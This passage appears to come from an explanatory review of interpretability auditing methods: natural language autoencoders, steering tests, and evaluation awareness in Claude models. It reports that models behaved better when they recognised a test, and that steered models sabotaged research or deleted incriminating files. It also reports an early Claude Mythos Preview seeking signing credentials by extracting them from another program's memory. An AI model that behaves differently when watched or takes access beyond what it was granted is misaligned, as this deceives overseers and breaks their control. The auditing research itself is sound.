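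The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented documents. When it wrote about reward-model errors, it may have used this knowledge to add details that were missing from the activation. The auditor would still have found the right answer, but the text would not be evidence that the activation contained it. Building an NLA also requires access to the model's weights as well as its activations.

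#### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the text describes it correctly. If the verbalizer always wrote "a Korean king" for passages about Korean records, the reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase into the right activation even when a passage mentioned no king.

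Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results partly support this. Their NLAs often invented details of the text, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, but false claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones did. The researchers therefore rely on themes that recur over several tokens and check important claims with other methods.

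One check is to edit the text and see whether the model's behaviour follows. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, with matching changes to related words, and calculated

Δ = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

They then steered the model with Δ at the line break, and it ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This may show only that Δ promotes the word "mouse", since the edit had added that word.

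A second test avoids this problem. Researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and steered with the difference. This made Opus give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, even though the edit added no words about odd numbers.

Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the choice, but not that it reveals a belief. The same steering would work if the activation represented the task's instructions or a leaning toward one answer. The test also steers with a direction made by the reconstructor, which might work even if the verbalizer's original text were wrong. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

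### Suppressing signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

NLAs also suggest that models often recognise that they are being tested without writing it down. NLA texts for Opus 4.6 mentioned an evaluation on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These figures don't show whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, which is what auditors most need to know.

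Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports a pre-release comparison of SAE features in early and late versions of the model. On prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, features for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were among those whose activation increased most during training. The model took no harmful action on any of 100 such prompts, and in over 80% of cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

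The researchers then steered against 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE features, including those that had grown. The other four were differences between activations on paired prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation.

| Steering on the 100 prompts | Harmful actions | Written mentions of a test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | over 80% |
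| Against a test-related direction | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | much lower for all 14 |
| Along ten random SAE features | 0% | somewhat lower |

The random features had the same length as the chosen ones, so the harmful actions were not just caused by disturbing the model. Paired-prompt directions varied in length, so the random features are a weaker control for them. The highest of the 14 results also overestimates the effect of a typical direction. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, took harmful actions on about 11% of the prompts without any steering.

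The effect depended on the kind of test. Harmful actions rose to a few percent on prompts about sabotaging research but stayed at zero on prompts about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

Another possible explanation is that the steering may have weakened the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. A steering direction could also represent both signs of a test and something related to ethics, though there was no sign of this in the labels or prompts. Negative steering also differs from ablation, so the experiment doesn't measure what the features normally contribute.

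The experiment still gave the developer information that the original test could not, because the model's answers alone looked perfect. An outsider with only API access could approach the same question by rewriting the prompts to look more realistic. The issue persists in Claude Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic's system card, the model's internals largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

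### A feature that worked in both directions

A feature's label can be correct and still lead an auditor to a wrong prediction. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes an early version of the model that had to submit a signed code change but lacked the signing credentials. The model searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

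Both weakening and strengthening the feature made the search less common, although strengthening it should have made the search more likely if the feature simply drove it. Weakening the feature left the model working on the task by ordinary means, but when the feature was strengthened, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to go on. In some other situations, moderate strengthening made the bad behaviour more common, and stronger steering then led to refusals.

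Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so weak steering makes the action more salient and strong steering triggers a refusal. This might also explain some of the reversed signs in the auditing game. The credential search results come from a single transcript, but they are another reason to test several strengths, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend, and to read the model's answers. The rate of credential searches alone would not have distinguished a model that never considered the action from one that refused to take it.
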